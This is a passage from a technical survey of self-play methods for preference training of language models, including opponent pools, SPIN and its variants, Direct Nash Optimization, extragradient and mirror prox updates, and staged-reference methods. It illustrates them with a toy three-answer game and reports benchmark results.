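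In the Sunday game, that weighting can cancel the benefit of the pool. If the newest policy always answers C and supplies 70% of the opponent's answers, the best response is B whatever the older policies do. The best response then becomes A, and after that C, which is the same cycle as when training against the newest policy alone. Runs that take small steps may not cycle like this, but the example shows that the guarantee of fictitious play does not extend to pools weighted towards recent versions.

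The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains against three pools. The first is a fixed-size league whose members have Elo ratings, which are calculated from match results. The current agent replaces the lowest-rated member when it overtakes that member's rating. The second pool contains hand-made weak players, and the third contains a long history of the agent's own checkpoints. Because a rating reduces each player to one number, a league that keeps only the highest-rated members can drop the one policy that beats the current agent. Keeping a long history makes this less likely.

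### What game-playing agents show

Patwa (2026), in *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, made the most direct comparison. Big 2 is a four-player card game in which the first player to get rid of all their cards wins. Patwa trained agents against the current policy, against earlier checkpoints from the same run, or against a fixed rule-based player called Smart. The table gives win rates against three players, where evenly matched players would each win 25% of games.

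| Learning method and opponent | Random | Greedy | Smart |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO, checkpoint pool | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q, checkpoint pool | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

PPO adjusts the policy directly, while Monte Carlo Q learns to predict the score each move leads to. The current policy was the best opponent in all six comparisons, even for an agent tested on beating Smart. Patwa suggests that agents facing old checkpoints use part of a limited budget on "stale mistakes" they have already learned to exploit.

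The differences are small for PPO. Each figure comes from 1,000 games, so the gaps between the first two rows are at most about one and a half standard errors. The differences are larger for Monte Carlo Q. Each setting had one training run, lasting 7 to 13 hours on a laptop, and Patwa warns against reading much into small differences. Random, Greedy and Smart are fixed players that don't look for weaknesses in the trained agent, so the test also doesn't measure the robustness a pool is meant to improve. Patwa says the pool's diversity might make agents more robust in longer runs.

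The strongest evidence for pools comes from drone racing. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained policies to race four drones at a time. Four policies that learned together avoided one another almost perfectly, but when each raced three copies of itself, it completed only about 60% of the course on average. Policies trained against their own past checkpoints completed about 90% in the same test. In 64,000 simulated races against mixed opponents, these policies reached about 80% completion. Adding separately trained policies to the pool raised completion further and cut the average lap from 5.06 to 4.96 seconds.

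The jointly trained drones failed because they had adapted to particular partners. Models in a preference comparison do not interact this way, since each writes without seeing the other's answer and only the judge sees both. Training against a pool of past versions might still protect a language model against cycling, but the drone result is weak evidence that it would.

One way to check for cycling is to play the final policy against its earlier versions. Rho and colleagues did this over three training runs, and the final policy won or drew more than half its games against every saved checkpoint. This is encouraging but weaker than winning half the games, because a policy that wins 30% of its games, draws 25% and loses 45% would also pass. Unlike Patwa, they do not compare training against the pool with self-play against the current policy, so their result does not show that the pool was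 needed.

### Frozen and refreshed opponents for language models

Researchers have also trained language models to play games, though usually without a pool. *MARSHAL* (2025) compares self-play with training against fixed expert opponents. The models trained against experts did worse than the self-play models on games outside their training. The model trained against an expert at Kuhn poker, a tiny card game, had the largest drop in performance on games other than poker. In earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, a frozen copy of the model was the best training partner, but they never replaced it with a newer one.

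Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, refreshed the opponent during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places, in which the seeker wins a point by matching the hider's choice and loses one otherwise. Before each of three blocks of 75 updates, the model played a frozen copy of its previous version to produce new training data. They then tested it in 50-round matches against a program that models how its opponent learns. In the better of two variants, the average payoff fell to −1.55 points per match partway through training and ended at 0.75, and the confidence intervals for both roles included zero. When the model played itself, the seeker's score rose from 6.8 points before training to 17 after it, and the hider's fell from −6.8 to −17. The three refreshes gave no reliable gain, though three are too few to say much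 about long runs.

Fictitious play can also run without training. In *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each policy is a written strategy, so old versions take almost no storage. A language model summarises each player's past strategies into one text, then writes a best response to the other players' summaries. The final output is also a summary of the whole history. Across 13 games and negotiations, this method beat single-round and multi-round prompting on average payoff and against opponents that adapted to exploit it. A summary may not behave like a random draw from the strategies it covers, a weakness the method shares with averaging parameters.

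### How little preference training has tested

There is very little evidence about averaged or pooled opponents from preference training of language models. No published experiment appears to compare training against a uniform pool of past checkpoints with training against the current policy when a preference model judges the answers. Nash-EMA comes closest, and no model trained with it beat plain self-play in Munos and colleagues' comparison. One version of *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) blends several past policies as opponents, but it also changes the number of players.

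The other tests use SPIN, which takes the winning answer from a dataset and has the model's previous version write the losing one. The dataset's answer always wins, without a judge comparing the two, so preference cycles cannot arise and the only possible benefit of older opponents is steadier training. Alami and colleagues point out that SPIN's official code already draws its losing answers evenly from the last two versions, although the published algorithm uses only one.

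They tested this choice on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with the same weak regularization towards the starting model in every run. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic.

| Iteration | Last version only | Last two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.63 | 46.65 |
| 1 | 46.57 | 47.19 |
| 2 | 46.69 | 47.60 |

The run trained against two versions finished 0.9 points ahead of the run trained against one. More than half of that gap comes from a single arithmetic benchmark, where the scores were 21.2 and 18.1. Part of the gap may be noise, because the runs differed by 1.1 points on that benchmark at iteration 0, when both faced the same opponent, the starting model. The benchmarks do not measure whether people prefer the answers.

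Alami and colleagues also tried full fictitious play, which draws losing answers evenly from every earlier version. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction-following, it slightly improved writing, humanities and science answers and slightly weakened reasoning. The gains were larger without the pull towards the starting model. These short runs barely test full fictitious play, because it only starts to differ much from using the last two versions at the third iteration.

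In *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) combine an average of past policies with a store of old answers. An EMA of the policy's parameters rewrites a random stretch of a good answer, and the result becomes the losing answer. Each pair enters a queue that discards the oldest first, and training samples the least-used pairs more often. The average follows the recursive formula, with the previous average in place of the initial model. They report that this beat training on the current policy's own answers, and that their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models outperformed SPIN. The comparison with SPIN changes the opponent, the queue and the rewriting together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the opponent.

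## Training on human-written answers against the previous checkpoint

Most of the methods described so far need a judge to decide which of two answers is better. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), introduced in the previous section, doesn't need one because it always treats the dataset's answer as better than the model's own. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) designed it for developers who have a supervised fine-tuning dataset, with one good answer to each prompt, but no preference data. They presented it in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*.

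### One round of SPIN

At the start of a round, the current model π_t writes an answer y′ to each prompt in the dataset. Training pairs y′ with the dataset's answer y and minimises the average of

$$\ell\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_t(y')}\Big),\qquad \ell(s)=\log(1+e^{-s}).$$

The logistic loss ℓ falls as its argument grows, so training raises the probability of the dataset's answer relative to that of the model's answer, with each probability divided by its value under a frozen copy of π_t. This is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference model. The trained model becomes π_{t+1} and generates the losing answers for the next round.

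Chen and colleagues derive this loss from a game between a discriminator and a generator. The discriminator f gives high values to answers from the dataset and low values to answers from π_t. The generator maximizes the value of its answers, with a KL penalty of strength λ for moving away from π_t. The solution is proportional to π_t(y) exp(f(y)/λ), and if the discriminator has the form f = λ log(π/π_t), that solution is π. Training the model as a discriminator therefore also produces the next generator, without a second network.

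Write d(y) for how often the dataset's authors would give answer y. If a round reaches the exact minimum of its loss, the new model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)\Big(\frac{d(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\Big)^{1/\lambda}.$$

Each round multiplies the log-ratio between the policy and d by 1 − 1/λ, apart from rescaling. At λ = 2 the log-ratio halves every round, and at λ = 1 the policy reaches d in one round. Below λ = ½ each round overshoots d and leaves the policy farther away than it started, so exact updates would diverge.

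Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for every round except the last, when they raised it to 5. At 0.1 the factor is −9, so exact updates would have ruined the model almost immediately. But their models improved, which suggests that each round stopped far short of the minimum. They made only two passes over the data per round, with a very low learning rate.

### A target set by the dataset

In the Sunday game, suppose the human-written answers mostly recommend reading, so that d = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The table shows exact SPIN updates starting from μ with λ = 2. The third column gives the share of training pairs with one A and one B in which B wins.

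| Rounds completed | Policy (A, B, C) | B's wins over A in the next round's pairs | Win rate against μ | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 86% | 0.500 | 0.060 |
| 1 | (0.38, 0.47, 0.16) | 71% | 0.478 | 0.062 |
| 2 | (0.28, 0.54, 0.18) | 61% | 0.468 | 0.072 |
| 3 | (0.24, 0.57, 0.19) | 56% | 0.464 | 0.076 |
| No limit | (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) | 50% | 0.460 | 0.080 |

Users prefer A to B in 70% of comparisons, but B wins 86% of the first-round training pairs between them. The dataset's answer always wins over the model's, so the same recommendation can win one pair and lose another. Over many pairs, one round's labels fit a Bradley–Terry model in which answer y has score log(d(y)/π_t(y)), where d(y) is how often the dataset gives that answer and π_t(y) is how often the model does. These scores change every round, and they all reach zero when the policy matches the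 dataset.

The final policy loses to the starting model 54% of the time because the loss doesn't measure what users prefer. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy matching d is a global minimum of the loss, and that any other policy is not if λ is chosen suitably. They acknowledge that a fixed target limits the trained model's performance. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has the same target, so any advantage of SPIN would come from getting closer to it with the same data.

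"Human-written" is also a loose description of the dataset in their experiments. It was a subset of UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the trained model could at best match the quality of another chat model.

In the original 2024 experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model built on Mistral-7B started with an average score of 58.14 on six benchmarks. Four rounds of SPIN raised the average to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16, while another pass of supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 57.23. The gains may have shrunk because the model was nearing its ceiling, but Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ fiftyfold for the last round, which would have slowed improvement in any case.

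### When the opponent catches up

A weak fixed opponent stops being informative because the policy nearly always wins. SPIN's opponent becomes less informative as it improves, because the choice of winner between answers of equal quality is arbitrary. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two papers from largely the same team, explain SPIN's instability with the extreme case in which the two answers are identical. The two terms inside the loss then cancel, so the loss is log 2 for every policy and training cannot favor one over another.

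This case is too extreme to explain much, since long answers are rarely identical. If the policy matches the dataset but writes varied answers, the loss still has its minimum at the current policy, as Chen and colleagues prove, but the gradient is zero only on average across pairs. At the start of every round the policy equals its frozen copy, so every pair has a loss of log 2 and the same weight in the gradient, whether the opponent is strong or weak. In late rounds the individual gradients are as strong as before, but their directions are increasingly random. With a single dataset answer per prompt, the model can end up fitting random differences between that answer and its own, which may be a likelier cause of decline than a flat loss.

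The measured decline varies between experiments. In the SPACE experiments, SPIN's average score on a set of benchmarks peaked at iteration 2 and then fell. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, ran SPIN for four iterations on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested it on two sets of six benchmarks, one older and one newer.

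| Model | Older benchmarks | Newer benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.28 | 13.40 |
| SPIN, iteration 1 | 57.13 | 13.88 |
| SPIN, iteration 2 | 57.26 | 14.17 |
| SPIN, iteration 3 | 57.47 | 14.34 |
| SPIN, iteration 4 | 57.61 | 14.14 |

Nearly two thirds of the gain on the older set came in the first iteration. The only drop was 0.2 points, on the newer set, so performance came closer to levelling off than to collapsing.

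SPIN can also make the dataset's answers less likely. The loss depends only on the gap between the dataset's answer and the model's, so training can lower the probability of both, as long as the model's answer falls faster. Li and colleagues observed a fall in the probability of the dataset's answers in their SPIN runs. Wang and colleagues found that the dataset's answers ended up less probable than the model's, even though their probability relative to the previous model had risen more.

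### T-SPIN and the initial model's answers

Wang and colleagues' remedy, T-SPIN, adds a third answer y₀ to each pair, written by the initial model and kept for the whole run. The loss is the average of

$$\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y)-\alpha\log\pi(y')\big)+w\,\ell\big(\alpha\log\pi(y')-\alpha\log\pi(y_0)\big),$$

where α scales the log-probabilities and w sets the weight of the new term. (The paper writes β for w.) The first term ranks the dataset's answer above the current model's, and the second ranks the current model's answer above the initial model's. When the current model catches up with the dataset, the second term still supplies a signal, because the initial model's answers do not improve.

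T-SPIN also drops the frozen copy π_t from the loss. Wang and colleagues derive this by replacing the generator's KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers. The loss then compares the model's own log-probabilities, so a higher training score always means a more probable answer.

These changes also move the target. Suppose the policy has already matched the dataset. The exact minimum of the T-SPIN loss is then not d but

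$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\frac{d(y)}{d(y)+w\,\mu(y)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

In the Sunday game with α = w = 1, a policy that already matches the dataset's (0.20, 0.60, 0.20) would move to (0.16, 0.42, 0.42). The probability of A falls because the initial model recommended the outdoors so often, and the probability of C, which the initial model rarely gave, more than doubles. Without the second term (w = 0), the policy would move to the even mixture whatever the dataset contained, because coin-flip pairs with no frozen copy favour equal probabilities for all answers. So the initial model's answers keep the policy changing, but they do not keep it moving towards the dataset. Short rounds limit how far it moves away.

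Wang and colleagues tested T-SPIN on two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Mistral, using 50,000 answers from a 200,000-answer subset of UltraChat. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and following instructions. They report larger and steadier gains than SPIN's, especially in mathematics and instruction-following, and the dataset's answers remained more probable than the model's own. T-SPIN also did about as well as supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 answers, and better on some tasks. It used a quarter of the annotated answers but more than a quarter of the computation, since the model also has to write new answers in every round.

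### SPACE and separate losses for real and synthetic answers

SPACE keeps the frozen copy but gives the dataset's answers and the model's answers a loss each. It uses noise contrastive estimation, a technique that learns a distribution by training a classifier to tell its samples from those of a known source. With k synthetic answers for every dataset answer, the loss is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma_k\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_t(y)}\Big)+k\,\log\sigma_{1/k}\Big(\log\frac{\pi_t(y')}{\pi(y')}\Big)\Big],\qquad \sigma_k(s)=\frac{1}{1+k\,e^{-s}}.$$

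The first term raises the probability of the dataset's answer and the second lowers that of the synthetic answer, and neither depends on the gap between the two. If the answers are identical, the terms balance exactly when π(y) = π_t(y), so the loss keeps the answer's probability unchanged, whereas SPIN's loss would let it drift. If the dataset's answer becomes less probable than it was under π_t, the first term raises it more strongly, which makes it harder for the probabilities of both answers to fall together.

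The exact minimum is d for any k, so in the Sunday game one exact round would take the policy from μ to (0.20, 0.60, 0.20). Wang and colleagues prove that the policy stays at d once it gets there. SPACE therefore has the same target and performance ceiling as SPIN.

SPACE does not remove the random verdicts either. With k = 1, the first gradient step of a SPACE round is identical to that of a SPIN round with λ = 1, since both losses raise the probability of the dataset's answer and lower that of the model's answer, each with weight one half. The methods differ only later in the round. If random verdicts cause SPIN's decline, SPACE can limit that decline but cannot prevent it.

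The experiments used Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. Scores rose from 37.68% to 46.02% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 23.63% to 35.90% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. SPACE with 50,000 dataset answers beat supervised fine-tuning with 200,000. Wang and colleagues also adapted two other gap-based losses, IPO and SimPO, to self-play, and SPACE outperformed both. This supports the idea that separating the losses helps, though the team ran the competing methods itself.

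### TPAW and teams of checkpoints

Li and colleagues' method, TPAW (team-based self-play with dual adaptive weighting), brings back older opponents. The losing answers come from the last three checkpoints, a much shorter history than fictitious play would use. Each checkpoint also serves as a reference point for scoring answers. For checkpoint j, the score of an answer is

$$P_j(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_j(y)},$$

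and training minimises, up to a constant factor, the average over all pairs of

$$\sum_{j=t-2}^{t} w_j\,\ell\big(a_j P_j(y)-P_j(y')\big).$$

Every pair counts three times, once for each checkpoint. Only the newest checkpoint has to write answers each round, because the method stores the pairs from the previous two checkpoints.

Two sets of weights adjust the loss. The weight a_j is 1 if the dataset's answer has become more probable than it was under checkpoint j. Otherwise it is a constant above 1, which trains the model more strongly to raise that answer's probability. The weights w_j add up to one for each pair and are largest for the checkpoint against which the model separates the two answers least well. If a weight falls below 0.01, the method sets it to zero and rescales the rest.

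When the two answers are identical, the weight a_j helps only if the answer has become less probable, in which case the extra weight pulls its probability back up. If the answer has become more probable, the loss is as flat as SPIN's. Using older checkpoints delays this problem because their answers differ more from the dataset's. But the window moves forward each round, and three similar consecutive checkpoints would leave TPAW with the same problem as SPIN. T-SPIN, by contrast, keeps an opponent from the initial model in every round.

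The first iteration has no earlier checkpoints, so TPAW differs from SPIN only in the extra weight it gives dataset answers. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, TPAW scored 57.27 on the older benchmarks and SPIN scored 57.13, so the weight did little by itself at that stage. Li and colleagues report that the complete method beat SPIN and the other baselines across several base models. DPO scored 58.55 on the older benchmarks, higher than all four SPIN iterations, but 13.50 on the newer ones, where SPIN was ahead from its first iteration.

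### Direct Nash Optimization

A stronger model's answer can also be included in the comparison without automatically winning. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the self-play update against the current policy, under which the average policy converges to the equilibrium. Its practical algorithm, DNO, adds one answer from a stronger teacher model to the current policy's own samples.

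For each prompt, the current policy writes five answers and the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, writes one. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge and scores all six side by side on a six-point scale. Only answers that score 5 or 6 can be winners. A loser must score at least two points below the winner, or one point below if the policy wrote the winner. The policy then trains on these pairs and a shrinking share of pairs from earlier rounds, using the DPO loss with π_t as the anchor.

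The algorithm estimates win rates by comparing each of the policy's five answers with the other four and the teacher's, so the opponent is roughly four parts current policy and one part teacher. The judge decides every comparison. In the Sunday game, a dataset answer recommending reading would lose 70% of its comparisons with a recommendation to go outdoors, and the policy would not copy it merely because of its source. The scoring step loses part of the theory, because giving each of the six answers a single score rules out cyclic preferences.

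Rosset and colleagues counted the new training pairs that each round of DNO produced.

| Training pairs built from | Teacher beats policy | Policy beats teacher | Policy beats policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 30,700 | 4,200 | 25,900 |
| Model after 1 round | 20,300 | 19,400 | 62,900 |
| Model after 2 rounds | 7,100 | 32,400 | 10,900 |

The policy's answer beat the teacher's in 7% of the first set of pairs and 64% of the last. SPIN's rule would have labelled all of the policy's answers as losers, about 100,000 in each round. The teacher's average score also fell from 4.99 to 4.59 over these rounds, although its answers were fixed in advance. The fall could have come from the prompts, which changed between rounds, or from the judge scoring each answer partly by comparison with the others beside it.

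Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt DNO with GPT-4o as teacher and judge. They and the original DNO group each tested three rules for using the teacher's answer. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds. Both sets of runs date from 2024. The columns are not comparable with each other because the judges and test opponents differ.

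| Rule for training pairs | Rosset and colleagues, Orca-2.5 (7B) | Tsai and colleagues, Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.76 | 31.71 |
| Teacher always wins, as in SPIN | 16.18 | 35.17 |
| Judge decides, but only teacher wins count | 21.61 | 37.98 |
| Judge decides, and any answer can win | 22.59 | 43.90 |

Making the teacher win automatically gave the worst result in both studies. The benefit of also training on the policy's own wins is less certain. It was one point in the first study and six in the second. Rosset and colleagues stress this step, but their stronger evidence comes from win rates without the length correction, 24.97 against 19.21, and the model trained on all pairs wrote longer answers. Tsai and colleagues also found that leaving out the teacher's answer lowered the score by 6 to 10 points, so the teacher seems useful as a competitor even though it makes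 a poor automatic winner.

These results come from single runs, and Tsai and colleagues saw differences of 5 to 10 points from changing the learning rate alone. GPT-4o also wrote the teacher's answers, rated the training pairs and judged the final test, so the scores may partly reflect how closely answers resemble GPT-4o's. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the pairs instead, the 8B model kept 62% of its gain. The other 38% may have been lost because the ratings were less accurate or because the model's answers resembled the judge's less.

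## Looking one step ahead and resetting the reference in stages

Plain self-play cycles because each update responds to the policy from before that update. Penalizing distance from the reference policy stops the cycling but shifts the point where training settles. Two families of methods aim to make the last model converge without storing past versions. Look-ahead methods score answers against a forecast of the next policy. Staged methods keep the penalty and periodically replace the reference with the current policy.

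### A trial step and a real one

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, use an established optimisation technique called extragradient. The policy takes a trial step, and the judge scores answers against the policy where the trial ended. The policy then returns to its starting point and takes the real step with the new scores. Without the penalty, the two half-steps are

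$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})}.$$

The opponent is the current policy in the first half-step and the trial policy in the second. Here is one full step in the Sunday game with η = 5, starting from a policy that recommends television too often.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
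| Scores against the current policy | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Look-ahead policy | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Scores against the look-ahead policy | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Policy after the real step | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Plain self-play would use the look-ahead policy as its next policy. Against the current policy, C's score is exactly average. The look-ahead policy produces B, which beats C, more often and A, which loses to C, less often, so the extragradient step lowers C's probability before B's has risen. Exploitability is 0.08 at the current policy, 0.09 after the plain step, and 0.07 after the extragradient step.

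The difference accumulates over many steps. Both runs below start from μ with η = 5 and no penalty.

| Step | Plain self-play | Exploitability | Extragradient | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.40, 0.04, 0.56) | 0.07 | (0.27, 0.18, 0.55) | 0.05 |
| 8 | (0.02, 0.27, 0.70) | 0.14 | (0.28, 0.47, 0.24) | 0.05 |
| 12 | (0.03, 0.92, 0.05) | 0.17 | (0.39, 0.26, 0.36) | 0.03 |
| 16 | (0.60, 0.40, 0.00) | 0.08 | (0.29, 0.38, 0.33) | 0.01 |

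Plain self-play spirals outwards because rescaling divides the three probabilities by a sum above one, which lowers their product. The extragradient step scores answers against a policy that beats the current one, so the current policy's answers score below one half on average. This brings the sum below one, and rescaling raises the product. In the worked step, the product rises from 0.024 to 0.026, whereas a plain step would lower it to 0.022. Near the even mixture, the spiral turns outwards again if η exceeds about 8.7. Each extragradient step needs two rounds of judging, so the sixteen steps in the table need as much judging as 32 plain ones.

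### Two proofs for one algorithm

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, present a closely related method, Nash mirror prox. Both half-steps solve a penalised problem that starts from π_k. The second is

$$\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_\pi\Big\{P(\pi\succ\pi_{k+1/2})-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)-\tfrac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_k)\Big\},$$

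and the first has π_k as the opponent. The full version of EGPO also includes the penalty towards μ. Written out, a mirror prox step of size η is an EGPO step of size η/(1 + ητ), so with exact updates the two methods are the same algorithm.

Their guarantees differ only because the proofs do. Both proofs show that the last policy approaches the equilibrium of the regularised game at a linear rate, meaning that the bound on the distance shrinks by a fixed factor per step. Zhou and colleagues' proof requires a step size of at most 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible answers. This limit is about 0.14 with three answers, but practically zero for a language model because N is so large. Tiapkin and colleagues allow steps up to 2 for any number of answers, and their result also covers exact EGPO because the two algorithms are the same.

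The table compares the number of steps after which different theorems guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from the regularised equilibrium at τ = 0.008, starting from the largest possible distance, 62.5 nats.

| Method | Opponent | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of policy and reference | 1,250,000 |
| Penalised self-play with step size τ | Current policy | 100,000 |
| Nash mirror prox | Current policy, then look-ahead policy | 410 |

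Mirror prox needs two rounds of judging per step, or about 820 in all. This is by far the best of the three guarantees, but it assumes exact scores and updates.

Zhou and colleagues also analyse noisy scores. The rate stays the same, but the bound stops falling at 4σ² log(3N)/τ, where σ² measures the noise. Lowering this floor to 0.1 in a three-answer game at τ = 0.008 would require averaging about 2,700 win-or-lose verdicts for each answer's score at every half-step. Small penalties require more verdicts because the update divides the scores by τ, which magnifies their errors.

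Look-ahead isn't always necessary. INPO's theorem gives a last-iterate guarantee for penalised self-play, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves one for carefully chosen step sizes. It also shows that the pull towards the current policy can be dropped when preferences are close enough to additive, meaning that each answer contributes its own score. The policy then jumps straight to its penalised best response every time. In the Sunday game, these jumps only just converge at τ = 0.1, closing roughly 5% of the remaining distance each time, and they do not converge at τ = 0.008.

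### Reusing the last round's scores

ONPO, the method in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, avoids the second round of judging. It assumes that scores change little between rounds and uses the last round's scores as a forecast. The method keeps an auxiliary policy π′ beside the policy that writes the answers:

$$\pi_t(y)\propto\pi'_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})},\qquad \pi'_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi'_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}.$$

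The judge scores answers once per round, against π_t. Eliminating the auxiliary policy gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\exp\big(\eta\,[\,2P(y\succ\pi_t)-P(y\succ\pi_{t-1})\,]\big),$$

so an answer whose score has fallen from 0.50 to 0.47 counts as if it had scored 0.44. Near the even mixture of the Sunday game, this update spirals inwards if η is below 5.

The proof shows that the average policy's duality gap in the original game, without a penalty, shrinks as 1/T rather than 1/√T. The forecast error is only as large as the change in scores, and the scores change only if the policy moves. The standard bound subtracts a term for that movement, which cancels the forecast error. With a penalty towards μ, the error would also include changes in log-probabilities, which the subtracted term cannot cancel. ONPO therefore drops the penalty, on the grounds that each update already stays close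 to the previous policy. However, small updates don't limit how far the policy drifts from μ over many rounds.

The printed bound on the duality gap after T rounds is 4√D/T for step sizes of at most one half, where D is log(1/μ(y)) for the answer y that μ gives least often. The bound cannot hold when D is large. Suppose one answer always beats all the others, which tie among themselves, and μ gives it probability e^−300. Its log-odds rise by at most about a quarter per round at first, so after 700 rounds the policy still almost never gives it and the gap is about 1, while the bound would be 0.1. The usual argument for optimistic methods gives 4D/T instead, which guarantees a gap of 0.1 after 12,000 rounds. That is still fewer than the 60,000 steps for plain self-play, but the number of rounds grows with D rather than √D.

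### Why a fixed reference biases the equilibrium

At an equilibrium of the original game, every answer that the policy uses scores one half against the policy. The equilibrium of the regularised game satisfies π(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ). If the scores are all equal, the exponential is the same for every answer, so π ∝ μ. The two equilibria therefore coincide only if the reference already gives those answers in their equilibrium proportions.

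Otherwise, unequal scores have to balance the pull of the reference. At the Sunday game's regularised equilibrium for τ = 0.1, C scores 0.58 and A scores 0.48. C's higher score pushes its probability up, but the reference gives C only 10% and pulls it back down.

The bias shrinks as τ does. Zhou's and Tiapkin's groups both prove that, with a small enough τ, their methods can approach the original equilibrium in a number of steps that grows roughly as one over the target accuracy. Those results start from a uniform reference, which for a language model would give every possible string the same probability. Tiapkin and colleagues suggest a reference that is uniform over the answers used by some equilibrium, but a developer would have to know those answers first.

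### Moving the reference to the last solution

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) removes the bias by solving a series of regularised games. The first game uses the starting model as the reference, and each game's solution becomes the reference for the next. The penalty strength can stay the same throughout, because the penalty exerts no pull on a policy that is its own reference. COMAL (Liu and colleagues) uses the same scheme, resetting the reference once training reaches the equilibrium of the current regularised game.

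The table shows exact stages in the Sunday game with τ = 0.1. The distance is the KL divergence from the even mixture to the policy.

| Stage | Equilibrium of the stage (A, B, C) | Distance | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 1 | (0.58, 0.17, 0.25) | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 2 | (0.40, 0.19, 0.41) | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 3 | (0.29, 0.27, 0.44) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | (0.27, 0.34, 0.39) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
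| 5 | (0.29, 0.37, 0.33) | 0.005 | 0.01 |

A run with a fixed reference would stay at the first stage's result however long it trained. The distance falls at every stage, even at the first, when exploitability rises. Write r for a stage's reference, p for its solution and π\* for an equilibrium of the original game. Taking logarithms of the stage's equilibrium condition and averaging gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,p)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*,r)-\frac{P(\pi^*\succ p)-\frac12}{\tau}-\mathrm{KL}(p,r).$$

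The equilibrium π\* always wins at least half the time, so each stage brings the policy closer to π\* by at least KL(p, r), the distance the policy moved in that stage. These movements add up to at most the starting distance from π\*, so they shrink to zero, and a policy that no longer moves is an equilibrium of the original game. Wang and colleagues prove this convergence and extend it to stages solved only approximately. Liu and colleagues also prove that the last policy converges.

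Staged references and look-ahead both approximate what optimisation theory calls a proximal point step. In each stage, the solution is the penalised best response to itself, with the penalty measured from the previous solution. Mirror prox was invented to approximate this step with two half-steps that are easy to compute. In practice, the methods differ in that EGPO and Nash mirror prox also permanently penalise distance from μ, while MPO and COMAL do not.

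Without that pull, the policy can drift to answers on which the judge is unreliable. Reaching the original game's equilibrium is useful only if the judge is right about the answers it contains. SPPO, which moves its anchor every round, declined in the longer RSPO runs, and a staged method with a weak judge could decline in the same way.

### From exact updates to a real model

Any method that converges on a regularised game can solve a stage. MPO uses magnetic mirror descent, which is the penalised self-play update with the reference called the magnet. COMAL's practical version uses INPO, and Nash-MD would also work. Each stage is its own training run, but it can use a fairly strong penalty and so converge quickly.

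The language-model update that Wang and colleagues print draws the second answer from the stage's reference instead of the current policy. If this is taken literally, each stage trains against a fixed opponent, and its solution is an unpenalised self-play step of size 1/τ from the old reference. In the Sunday game, such steps circle. The convergence theorem assumes that both players adapt within a stage, so it does not cover this version.

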